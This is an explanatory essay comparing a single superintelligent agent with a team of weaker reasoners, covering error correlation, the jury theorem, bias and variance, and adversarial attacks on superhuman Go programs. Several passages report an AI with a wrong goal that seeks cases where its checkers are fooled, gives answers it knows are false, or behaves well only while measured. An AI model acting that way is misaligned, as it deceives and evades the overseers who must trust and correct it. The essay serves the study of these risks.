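# One Superintelligent Agent or a Diverse Team of Lesser Reasoners: Which Makes Fewer Errors

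## The choice between one superior reasoner and a diverse team

An important decision can go to one highly capable reasoner or to several less capable ones whose judgements are combined into a single verdict. Juries, medical boards and committees of engineers rely on the belief that a group can judge better than one person, while a patient who seeks out the best surgeon in the country acts on the opposite belief. The same choice now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). A buyer can pay for the strongest model or poll several cheaper ones, and some AI companies aim to build a single system that would outperform every human at nearly every intellectual task.

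Suppose an electricity grid operator receives a request to push more current through an old transmission line. The extra load will keep a city supplied on a cold evening if the line is sound, but it may permanently burn out the line if the line needs maintenance. One AI system judges 95 of 100 such requests correctly, while three lesser systems each judge 90 of 100 correctly and decide by majority. The operator cannot yet tell from these figures which arrangement to trust.

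### The single agent and the team

The *single agent* is a reasoner more capable than any team member, and the operator could give it the whole decision. Here it is right 95% of the time. It may or may not be *superintelligent*, which means far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against rushing to build such systems with more than 71,000 signatures, has a similar threshold: significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Neither definition requires the agent to be free of error.

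Bostrom also left open what a superintelligence is made of. An ensemble of networked computers would qualify, but a company or the scientific community would not, because it is not an intellect and does worse than one human brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. A superintelligence could therefore have many parts, but the number of processors matters less to the operator than the number of separate judgements and whether those judgements can differ.

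A *team* is several reasoners, human or artificial, each less capable than the single agent, who combine their judgements into one decision. A team is worth having only if it is more accurate than its *best member*, the most accurate reasoner in it, and not all teams are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen language models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all fifteen was correct on only 84.3%.

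### Why independence matters

Reasoners make *independent errors* when the fact that one is wrong on a case does not change the probability that another is wrong on it. If the operator's three lesser systems err independently, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, where the factor of 3 is there because any of the three systems could be the one that is wrong. The majority is right either way, so the team is right 97.2% of the time, compared with 95% for the single agent.

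If the three always err together, perhaps because they all rely on the same outdated inspection record, the second and third votes never change the outcome. The team is then right 90% of the time, and the single agent does better. Adding more members would not help. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a standard model of correlated errors among equally accurate voters, that the error rate of even an unlimited number of voters approaches that of one voter as the correlation becomes perfect.

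Most real teams share some errors but not all. Suppose that 5% of requests mislead all three systems at once, and that the remaining errors are independent, so that each system is still right 90% of the time. The majority is then right on about 94.2% of requests, slightly less often than the single agent. Adding more systems of the same kind could raise this figure towards 95% but never above it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that if shared influences only add noise, and each voter stays more likely right than wrong, the majority still converges on the truth as voters are added. Adding voters does not help in situations that make the whole committee more likely wrong than right.

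*Error correlation*, usually written ρ (rho), is how strongly two reasoners tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for reasoners who always fail together. In the example with the 5% of misleading requests it comes to about 0.47. That is a realistic value: Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average of 0.46 among fifteen recent models on a mix of standard tests. Forecasting errors can be more tightly linked still. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which covers 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three well-known models correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. (An error there is a distance between forecast and outcome rather than a wrong verdict, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.)

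The *shared-failure rate*, written β (beta), is the fraction of cases on which every member of the team is wrong. Chen points out that a vote, or any other rule that adopts one member's answer, can be right on at most 1 − β of cases. He also proves that pairwise correlation, ρ, does not determine β once a team has three or more members. For example, suppose three systems each err on 10 of 100 requests, and each pair errs together on exactly one request. If that request is the same for all three pairs, β is 1%. If it is different for each pair, β is zero, although ρ is the same.

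### Bias, variance and the two ways to misjudge a request

A reasoner can also give different answers to the same case. *Variance* is the part of its error that changes from one attempt to the next, as when a system approves the request in the morning and rejects the identical request in the afternoon. *Bias* is the part that recurs on every attempt, as when a system always applies an obsolete maintenance code to the transmission line.

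Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated bias from variance by asking the same model the same question, usually thirty times or more. On a multiple-choice question, bias appears as a preference for one particular wrong answer, and variance as answers that change between attempts. When they averaged larger and larger groups of answers to difficult science questions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. Asking one system repeatedly and averaging its answers can therefore reduce its variance, but to expose its bias, the operator needs something that does not share that bias.

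The operator can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* allows an action that the operator should have stopped, and here it burns out the line. A *false rejection* stops an action that the operator should have allowed, and here it leaves part of the city without power for an evening. One error usually does more harm than the other.

A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone makes the whole decision fail. The single agent is one if the operator does whatever it recommends. A team may contain one too, such as a temperature sensor that all three systems read or the program that counts their votes.

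### Three positions

Some hold that greater intelligence removes the errors that matter. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that respecting a much smarter agent means recognizing that it may also see whatever flaw you see in a plan. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the argument more carefully. It calls an agent "efficient" relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its mistakes and cannot think of a better strategy for its goals than the one it adopts. Such an agent may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you have no grounds for expecting its estimate to be too high rather than too low. Weaker reasoners would then have little to add. However, an agent that is efficient relative to you may not be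 efficient relative to every team member, since one of them may know something it does not, such as something they saw that morning. It is also disputed whether a superintelligence would stop making serious mistakes at the edge of its abilities.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep intellectual breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than from one superintelligent agent. They are writing about discovery, where a group can benefit from one good idea among many bad ones. A group making a yes-or-no approval has less room for error, because it must also recognise which of its members is right.

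A third view is that the answer depends on the ability gap, on shared failures and on how much harm each kind of error does. The arithmetic above supports the first two conditions. An agent that is right 95% of the time loses to three independent systems at 90% and narrowly beats three that share half their errors, while an agent at 98% beats both teams. Chen's measurements on 67 models also support these two conditions. Combining models rarely beat using the best one unless there was a strong signal about which model to trust on which question, and the gains came from models that failed on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models agreed more, so upgrading every member of a team can make the members more accurate but less independent.

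### Average accuracy, disaster and warning

Arguments about whether to choose one superior reasoner or a diverse team often conflate three questions: which is more accurate on average, which has the smaller chance of disaster, and which is more likely to notice an error in time. The team can do better on one question and the single reasoner on another, even in the same example.

The operator's three systems again err independently, each on 10% of dangerous requests and 10% of safe ones, but the operator now raises the load only if all three approve. A dangerous request gets through only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for the single agent. However, the team turns down 27.1% of safe requests, because each needs three correct approvals, while the single agent turns down 5%. If half of all requests are dangerous, the team is right 86.4% of the time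 and the single agent 95%. The team is therefore worse on average but makes one fiftieth as many false approvals, so an operator who considers a burnt-out line far worse than a cold evening should prefer it. That advantage depends on the systems erring independently. If they always err together, they approve 10% of dangerous requests, twice the single agent's share.

Noticing an error requires only one reasoner who sees the problem and someone who listens. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority vote fell 14 percentage points short of that. The models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a correct minority often faced a majority that agreed on one wrong answer. A procedure that halts on any dissent would have caught many of those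 errors, but it would also have halted constantly. Part of the 98.4% must also be luck, since at least one of fifteen models choosing among a few options will sometimes guess correctly.

A single agent gives no such warning unless it doubts its own answer, and Singer and Garzino Demo object that a model criticising itself tends to have the same gaps that caused the error. For the transmission line, the warning must also come before the current rises, because a committee that reaches the right conclusion the next morning notices the error too late to prevent anything.

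### Mistaken reasoning and a wrong goal

The errors discussed so far have been errors of fact or reasoning, but a system can also reason well in pursuit of a goal that nobody wanted it to have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without realising it, such as when an AI agent overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, even if the resulting damage looks the same.

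Greater intelligence makes mistakes rarer, but it also makes a system with a wrong goal better at achieving that goal. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, along with staged deployment and separate checks on the safety of each action. To guard against a system with a wrong goal, they would treat it as an untrusted insider, monitor what it does and restrict what it can access.

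A team therefore needs different strengths for each danger. To catch a mistake, its members should know different things and report honestly what they see. To stop a competent system with a wrong goal, the team needs members who do not share that goal, who can inspect the system's work, and whose refusal blocks the action. The 97.2% figure does not apply to the second danger, because it rests on the assumption that errors occur regardless of who might catch them. A system with a wrong goal can look for a request on which its colleagues will be fooled. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are false, and whose answers still withstand human scrutiny.

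Researchers disagree about whether mistakes or wrong goals deserve more attention. Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misalignment or deliberate misuse, because ordinary safety engineering already handles human mistakes well. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the more their errors came from variance, and they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. These views are partly compatible, because accidents can be more common than failures from wrong goals and still do less harm. The variance result is also weak evidence about how often training instils a wrong goal, because Hägele and colleagues believed that the objectives in their tasks were well specified. Bias alone doesn't show that a system has a wrong goal either, since a system that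 misreads the same gauge every day is biased but may still be pursuing exactly what the operator asked for.

### The order of the steps

A person can make this choice, or judge someone else's, in seven steps. The early steps take little effort and are sometimes enough to decide.

1. Estimate which errors remain as the single agent's intelligence grows. A team can help only with errors that still occur.
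2. Calculate how many independent reasoners of a given accuracy would match the single agent.
3. Judge whether reasoners with different methods would find what the best reasoner misses.
4. Test whether the single agent can do the team's work by itself, for instance by answering repeatedly or criticising its own answers.
5. Measure how often every reasoner fails on the same case, because the calculation in step 2 takes independence for granted.
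6. Choose the members and the rule that combines their answers, with the costs of false approval and false rejection in view.
7. Settle who may act on the verdict, and look for the single points of failure that remain.

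## Estimating which errors remain as intelligence grows

The grid operator first has to find out why the single agent gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, and whether a more capable agent would get the same requests wrong. Some people expect mistakes to almost disappear above a certain level of intelligence, while others expect every agent, however capable, to keep failing at some hard tasks.

### Whether skill requires failure

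The argument that errors will persist as intelligence grows starts from how agents learn skills. Reading about a task supplies facts, but doing it reliably takes practice, which consists largely of failing and adjusting. Someone who has read every manual on transmission lines will still misjudge the first few they work on. Skill at one task carries over less well to other tasks the less similar they are, and there is always a harder task that the agent has not practised. If all this is true, there will always be a gap between the hardest tasks an agent attempts and the hardest it does reliably. A superintelligence might run a city's grid faultlessly but still make mistakes in physics that no human understands.

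Greater intelligence would then make errors rarer on any given task but could make the remaining ones more dangerous, since an agent that handles larger forces can do more damage by accident. People would also struggle to judge these errors, which would occur at the edge of the agent's abilities and far beyond their own. This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to recommend a team, because the errors it predicts are the ones weaker reasoners are least able to recognise.

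One objection is that people also learn from other people's failures. Schools and books exist for this purpose, and a capable agent might find a great deal of practical skill in existing records that nobody has used yet. But records cover only what somebody has tried, so they help less with something radically new, though how much less is an open question.

A more ambitious objection is that an extremely capable agent could make its mistakes in simulation. A simulated gas may contain millions of molecules, but they all follow the same few rules, so the agent needs little data to learn them. It could then use a model of atoms to simulate molecules, a model of molecules to simulate cells, and so on up to whole societies. This works only if the real world has the same structure as the simulation. Supporters of the objection also accept that the agent cannot simulate a mind smarter than itself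 without in effect building one. The grid operator's difficulty is more ordinary. Engineers understand the physics of an overheated conductor well, but someone still has to inspect the line, because no simulation can reveal that one particular joint has corroded.

An agent might also avoid the need for practice by thinking for the equivalent of a thousand years and then launching a hundred different attempts at once, only one of which has to succeed. This approach suits a search for a new drug, but not the operator, who has only one line and may burn it out on the first attempt.

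Other critics accept that errors will persist but deny that they matter much. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a serious gap, yet mistakes of that kind have never threatened human superiority over chimpanzees. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that a hostile superintelligence will defeat itself through clumsiness. It is less useful to the operator, who loses the line whether or not the agent remains superior in general. The mathematicians who checked Wiles's proof for publication found the gap, which chimpanzees could not have done. Weaker reasoners can correct a stronger one if they are close enough in ability to follow its work, or if they can test the result without following the work.

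### An agent that knows it can be wrong

A single agent that recognised its own fallibility could ask for help before acting. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore accused several writers on AI risk of ruling this out without noticing. In one scenario he criticises, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, however strongly they object. Loosemore calls the underlying assumption the "doctrine of logical infallibility", meaning that once the AI has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when it meets evidence that it has.

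Loosemore thinks such an agent would be incoherent. An AI as intelligent as its creators would know that its abstract concepts fit the world imprecisely, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities contain unavoidable errors. It would also know that it often has to cut a search short and that its conclusion may depend on where it stopped. It would therefore have strong reason to treat its engineers' protests as evidence that it may be wrong.

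The usual reply is that the scenario doesn't need infallibility. The AI can doubt all its beliefs and fully understand that people do not want the drip. It goes ahead because its goal is happiness as the programmers happened to define it, and that definition doesn't include what people want. Loosemore objects that we would call a person who proposed such a plan insane, so calling the AI superintelligent relies on a strange definition of intelligence.

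The two sides are partly discussing different failures, mistakes and misalignment. Loosemore is persuasive about mistakes, since nothing prevents a capable agent from doubting its own reasoning, and he notes that real AI developers routinely build in sanity checks. The reply to him is stronger on misalignment, because doubting its beliefs does not correct an agent's wrong goal. Even with mistakes, general self-doubt helps only to a point, because an agent that knows it gets one request in twenty wrong must still work out which one before it can ask for help.

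### Errors that have disappeared

AI systems have recently stopped making many errors that had seemed likely to persist. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise. The failures in 2025 therefore did not show a lasting limit on what AI systems could solve.

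People give better systems harder work, so a fixed test cannot show whether the gap between attempting a task and doing it reliably has closed. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled human would need, before a system's success rate falls to a given level. In May 2026 it put the length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the length for 80% success at 3 hours 6 minutes. A user who wants this model to fail one time in five instead of one in two must therefore choose tasks less than a fifth as long.

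An approval that could burn out a transmission line requires a success rate well above 80%. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of a task, a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The reported 80% figure is shorter than 5 hours, so this model fails on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict, and its 99% length may be shorter than 14 minutes. METR's tasks are mostly computer work, so these lengths do not apply directly to the grid, but they do show that the tasks an operator can rely on a system to complete may be much shorter than the longest ones it can sometimes complete.

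### Separating slips from fixed errors

Whether a team would help with the remaining errors depends partly on whether the agent repeats them. Suppose the agent can approve a request, approve half the extra load, send a crew to inspect the line first, or reject the request. Inspection is the right answer. In ten attempts, the agent chooses inspection six times, half the load three times and full approval once.

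We can split the error into bias and variance by writing each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the option chosen and a 0 for each of the others. The error of an attempt is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 when the agent is right and 2 when it is wrong. With four wrong answers in ten, the average error is 0.8.

The agent's average answer is 0.6 for inspection, 0.3 for half the load, 0.1 for full approval and 0 for rejection. The squared distance between this average and the correct answer is the squared bias: 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The variance is the average squared distance between the separate attempts and the agent's own average answer, which comes to 0.54. Together they make up the whole error:

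error = bias² + variance, or 0.8 = 0.26 + 0.54

About two thirds of this agent's error is therefore variance. Suppose a second agent is also right 60% of the time, but given ten requests, it answers the same six correctly on every attempt and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the other four. Its average error is again 0.8, but all of it is squared bias. If the operator asks each agent every request a hundred times and takes the most common answer, the first agent's answer will almost certainly be correct, while the second agent will still get the same four requests wrong.

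Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that comes from variance in models from mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on difficult science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and responded to safety questions on topics such as disconnection. For software, the researchers recorded which tests each repair passed, so a model that failed different tests on different attempts had high variance. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, but squared differences gave qualitatively similar results.

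Harder questions might explain why variance made up a larger share of error when reasoning was longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of error in the longer attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models did better on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest. As the models grew, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend was noisy. On hard questions, then, larger models reduced their fixed errors (bias) at least as fast as their inconsistent slips (variance). The pattern was clearer in small networks trained to imitate a procedure for finding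 the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

If this pattern holds for more capable systems, it weakens the case for a diverse team, because the operator can remove slips by asking one agent repeatedly and averaging its answers, as illustrated with o4-mini. Letting models reason for longer helped only slightly. However, averaging requires the situation to stay the same between answers. The grid operator can collect dozens of verdicts before anyone touches the line, but a system that controls the grid from minute to minute changes the situation with its first action.

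One kind of bias may not shrink as capability grows. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. As models improve, the first part and the variance may both approach zero, and the researchers worry that the mismatch between the objective and people's intentions would then make up most of the remaining error. If an agent's training rewarded it for keeping the power on and never counted damage to old power lines, a more capable version would get better at earning that reward while still neglecting the lines.

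### Disputes over the measurements

Several critics think these results support much less than Hägele and colleagues first claimed. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected to calling the share of error due to variance "incoherence", because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent although it almost never errs. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also read the results on model size as mixed at best, and doubted that any of the results apply to a superintelligence that behaves well only while people are measuring it. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act randomly, so skilled play could count as incoherence.

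One of the paper's authors conceded in the same discussion that the name had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The current version uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the paper but apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy. He argued that more intelligent systems made more incoherent errors in two of the three settings that compare them, and that trends measured in small systems are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

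The two settings he relies on are weaker evidence than that count suggests. One is the exercise with the mathematical bowl, and the other is a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence, so it records opinions rather than errors. Only the third setting, which had mixed results, tests working language models. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues themselves describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

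RobertM's objection about shares matters to the operator too. Suppose one agent errs on 10% of requests and half of those errors are fixed, while a better agent errs on 1% and all of its errors are fixed. The better agent has twice the share of fixed errors but only a fifth as many of them. To decide whether a team is worth having, the operator needs to know the number of fixed errors, not their share.

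The finding that answers vary more after longer reasoning is firmer, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that the effect could come from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only a few of the possible answers, and a long chain can support more, so longer attempts would vary more whichever model made them. Even if that explanation is right, the operator has reason to ask again when the agent takes unusually long over a request.

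### Superhuman Go programs and a simple trick

Nobody chose the questions in these measurements to fool the model, but an opponent will look for ones that do. For example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. The researchers could run its network on any position but could not see its internal weights. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

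The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo to block this trick and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. More search made the error less frequent but did not remove it. The second attacker still won 95.7% of games when the patched KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when the unpatched KataGo used ten million.

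Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The defense is simple enough to explain to a novice. In these positions, much weaker reasoners could see a danger that a superhuman one missed.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from hand-written positions containing the trap. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new exploits and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network, in case the old type judged groups of stones too locally to recognise a large ring. Each defence made attacks harder, but new attackers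 still beat all three.

| Defence | Attacker's share of wins | Search steps per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 91% with a new trick, 65% with a ring | 512 and 4,096 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% from one attacker, 42% from another | 512 and 65,536 |
| Different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

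In the new trick in the first row, which involved no ring, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The program that had gone through nine rounds reliably beat the earlier attackers, but another attacker, trained with less than 5% as much compute, won 81% of games against it. That attacker won only 4% once the defender used 4,096 steps.

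Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that practises only against copies of itself meets opponents with the same weaknesses, so its training may never expose them. Their proposals include training against a much wider variety of attacks, learning methods that may discover such strategies on their own, and defences that adapt while an attacker is still learning. These proposals support variety in training, but they don't show that a committee of several Go programs would have been safe. Wang and colleagues' attack worked against a range of superhuman programs, so a human who knew about rings would have been a more useful addition than another program.

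The attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact, unchanging copy of their victim. An operator can deny other attackers these advantages, and an agent is harder to exploit when its opponents get few attempts and no copy. This protection comes from the security around the agent rather than from its intelligence.

### Sorting the single agent's errors

The operator can begin by testing the agent on past requests whose correct answers are now known. Suppose the agent judges 200 of them ten times each, and 100 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong. Forty of these errors are *random slips*, scattered over requests that it usually judged correctly, and taking the most common verdict on each request would remove them. The other sixty come from *systematic blind spots*, six requests that it misjudged every time. The agent would still get those six wrong, which is 3% of the 200. On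 ordinary requests, a team can therefore improve on the same agent asked repeatedly by at most three percentage points.

Weaker reasoners can catch random slips, but so can another attempt by the same agent, which may well take fewer resources. They can catch errors from a systematic blind spot only if they do not share it, and the errors of more accurate models tend to overlap more. Someone with different information, such as the engineer who inspected the line last month, is a good candidate for catching these errors.

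Before adding more reasoners, the operator can test whether a simpler remedy works. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that loses track of something it read earlier, one that fails to ask for information it could easily get, and one with wrong values. It proposes repeating the failed case with the crucial fact restated just before the decision, and then with an explicit opportunity to ask for more information. The author expects these two changes to fix most failures, but offers no data. Any failures that remain could also come from bad reasoning, so they don't prove that the agent has wrong values. Still, the test takes little effort, and if an agent overlooked a maintenance warning on page 3 of a long file, a better form may help more than adding reasoners.

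Old requests reveal little about *errors under attack*. To find them, the operator has to pay skilled people to try to fool the agent, and pay them again after every repair, since the repaired Go programs lost mainly to new attacks. Weaker reasoners can catch such errors when the attack exploits a peculiarity of the agent. The original ring attacker won only 2.5% of games against the program with the different network. A version retrained against that program won 78%, even though the program searched much further ahead in those games. A weaker reasoner of a different design is therefore good protection against an opponent who has studied only the agent, but an opponent who can study both will prepare for both.

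*Errors on unfamiliar cases* are the hardest to estimate. The operator can set aside whole categories the agent has never dealt with, such as a new type of cable or a kind of storm, and check how far its accuracy drops. This only tests kinds of novelty the operator has thought of, and the drop may be larger on others. Someone familiar with a case that is new to the agent can catch the error, but weaker reasoners have no particular advantage when a case is new to everybody, and they may not even understand questions at the limit of a superintelligence's abilities.

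An objection from a weaker reasoner also becomes less informative as the agent improves. Suppose a colleague is right on 90% of yes-or-no requests and errs independently of the agent. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the colleague is right in about a third of their disagreements. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, the colleague is right in fewer than one in a hundred. An operator who accepted every objection would then mostly replace correct verdicts with wrong ones.

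The colleague can still help by giving the operator something to check, such as a photograph of the corroded joint. Where nobody has relevant experience, the operator can sometimes raise the current in small steps and stop if the line heats up faster than the agent predicted. Reading the thermometer takes no special intelligence, but the method works only if signs of trouble appear before the damage occurs.

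## Calculating how many independent reasoners match a stronger one

After estimating how often the single agent errs, the operator can calculate how many weaker reasoners would together be as accurate. This calculation assumes that the reasoners err independently, which favours the team. If they share errors, the team needs more members, and it may be that no number is enough.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

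The French mathematician Condorcet, in *Essai sur l’application de l’analyse à la probabilité des décisions* (1785), studied a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Each member picks the correct answer with the same probability, p, and the members err independently. The number of members, n, is odd, so there are no ties. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. If p is below one half, its accuracy falls as the group grows and approaches zero. If p is exactly one half, the group's size makes no difference.

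The majority's accuracy is the total probability of all the outcomes in which more than half the members are right:

majority accuracy = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k from the n members. With five members who are each right 80% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205, exactly four with probability 0.410, and all five with probability 0.328. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time.

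Adding more of these reasoners improves accuracy because they correct more verdicts than they spoil. Suppose three have voted and two more join them. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. The first three are wrong by one vote on 9.6% of requests, and both newcomers are right 64% of the time, so they correct a wrong verdict on 6.1% of requests. The first three are right by one vote on 38.4% of requests, but both newcomers are wrong only 4% of the time, so they spoil a correct verdict on 1.5%. Accuracy rises by the difference, from 89.6% to 94.2%. When each member is right less than half the time, newcomers spoil more verdicts than they correct. Three reasoners who are each right 40% of the time reach the correct verdict on 35.2% of requests, while thirteen of them do so on only 22.9%.

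Each further pair adds less than the one before, because close votes become rarer as the group grows:

| Reasoners, each right 80% of the time | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% |
| 7 | 96.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% |
| 13 | 99.3% |

It therefore takes seven of these reasoners to beat the operator's agent at 95%, 13 to beat an agent at 99%, and 21 to beat one at 99.9%. These numbers depend heavily on the members' accuracy. Beating the 99% agent takes five reasoners at 90%, 31 at 70%, and 133 at 60%. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives a formula for trading accuracy against numbers, which implies that the required group size is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − ½)². When members are only slightly better than chance, halving that advantage roughly quadruples the required size.

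Real teams rarely have equally accurate members. Grofman and colleagues report that the average accuracy can be used as p if the members' accuracies are spread symmetrically around it. If the spread is lopsided, the average may be a poor substitute. In one of their examples, one member is always right and the other two are each right 28% of the time. Their average accuracy is 52%, but the majority is right on only 48.2% of questions.

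The jury theorem's conclusion that larger groups are more reliable is better supported than its conclusion that huge groups are almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* argues that only the second depends on unjustified assumptions.

### How much each vote should count

Giving each reasoner one vote is a poor rule when some are much more accurate than others. Suppose that two reasoners, right 90% and 80% of the time, vote to approve a request and a third, right 95% of the time, votes to reject it. If approval is correct, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036. If rejection is correct, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.019. If the operator had no reason to favour either answer before the vote, the odds are 36 to 19 for approval, so the operator should side with the two weaker reasoners.

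The same comparison works for any group. Each reasoner's *odds* of being right are p/(1 − p), which is 9 for a reasoner at 90%, 4 for one at 80% and 19 for one at 95%. The operator multiplies the odds of everyone who voted to approve, does the same for everyone who voted to reject, and picks the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote gets the weight

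w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the side with more total weight wins. Because this rule picks the likelier answer for every possible pattern of votes, no other rule can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, independently applied this result to group decisions, and engineers already knew it from work on pattern recognition.

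A reasoner who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero. One below 50% gets a negative weight, because its vote for one answer is evidence for the other. A reasoner's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the other members of the team. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of three who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third member's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow the third member alone. If the first member improves to 65%, the first two together outweigh the third, and the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time.

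Weighting votes can make a team more accurate than its best member even when an equal vote would not. In another of their examples, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the stronger members. Under the best weights, the two stronger members decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when those two disagree. The group is then right 92.7% of the time.

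### When to overrule the stronger agent

The weights also determine whether to follow the team or the agent when they disagree. An 80% reasoner has a weight of ln 4 = 1.386, and a 99% agent has a weight of ln 99 = 4.595, equal to about 3.3 of the weaker reasoners. The team therefore outweighs the agent only if at least four more of its members vote against the agent's answer than for it. Only this margin matters because opposing votes cancel, so four votes against and none for count the same as nine against and five for.

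| Margin of 80% reasoners against the agent | Chance that a 99% agent is right | Chance that a 99.9% agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 27.9% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 49.4% |

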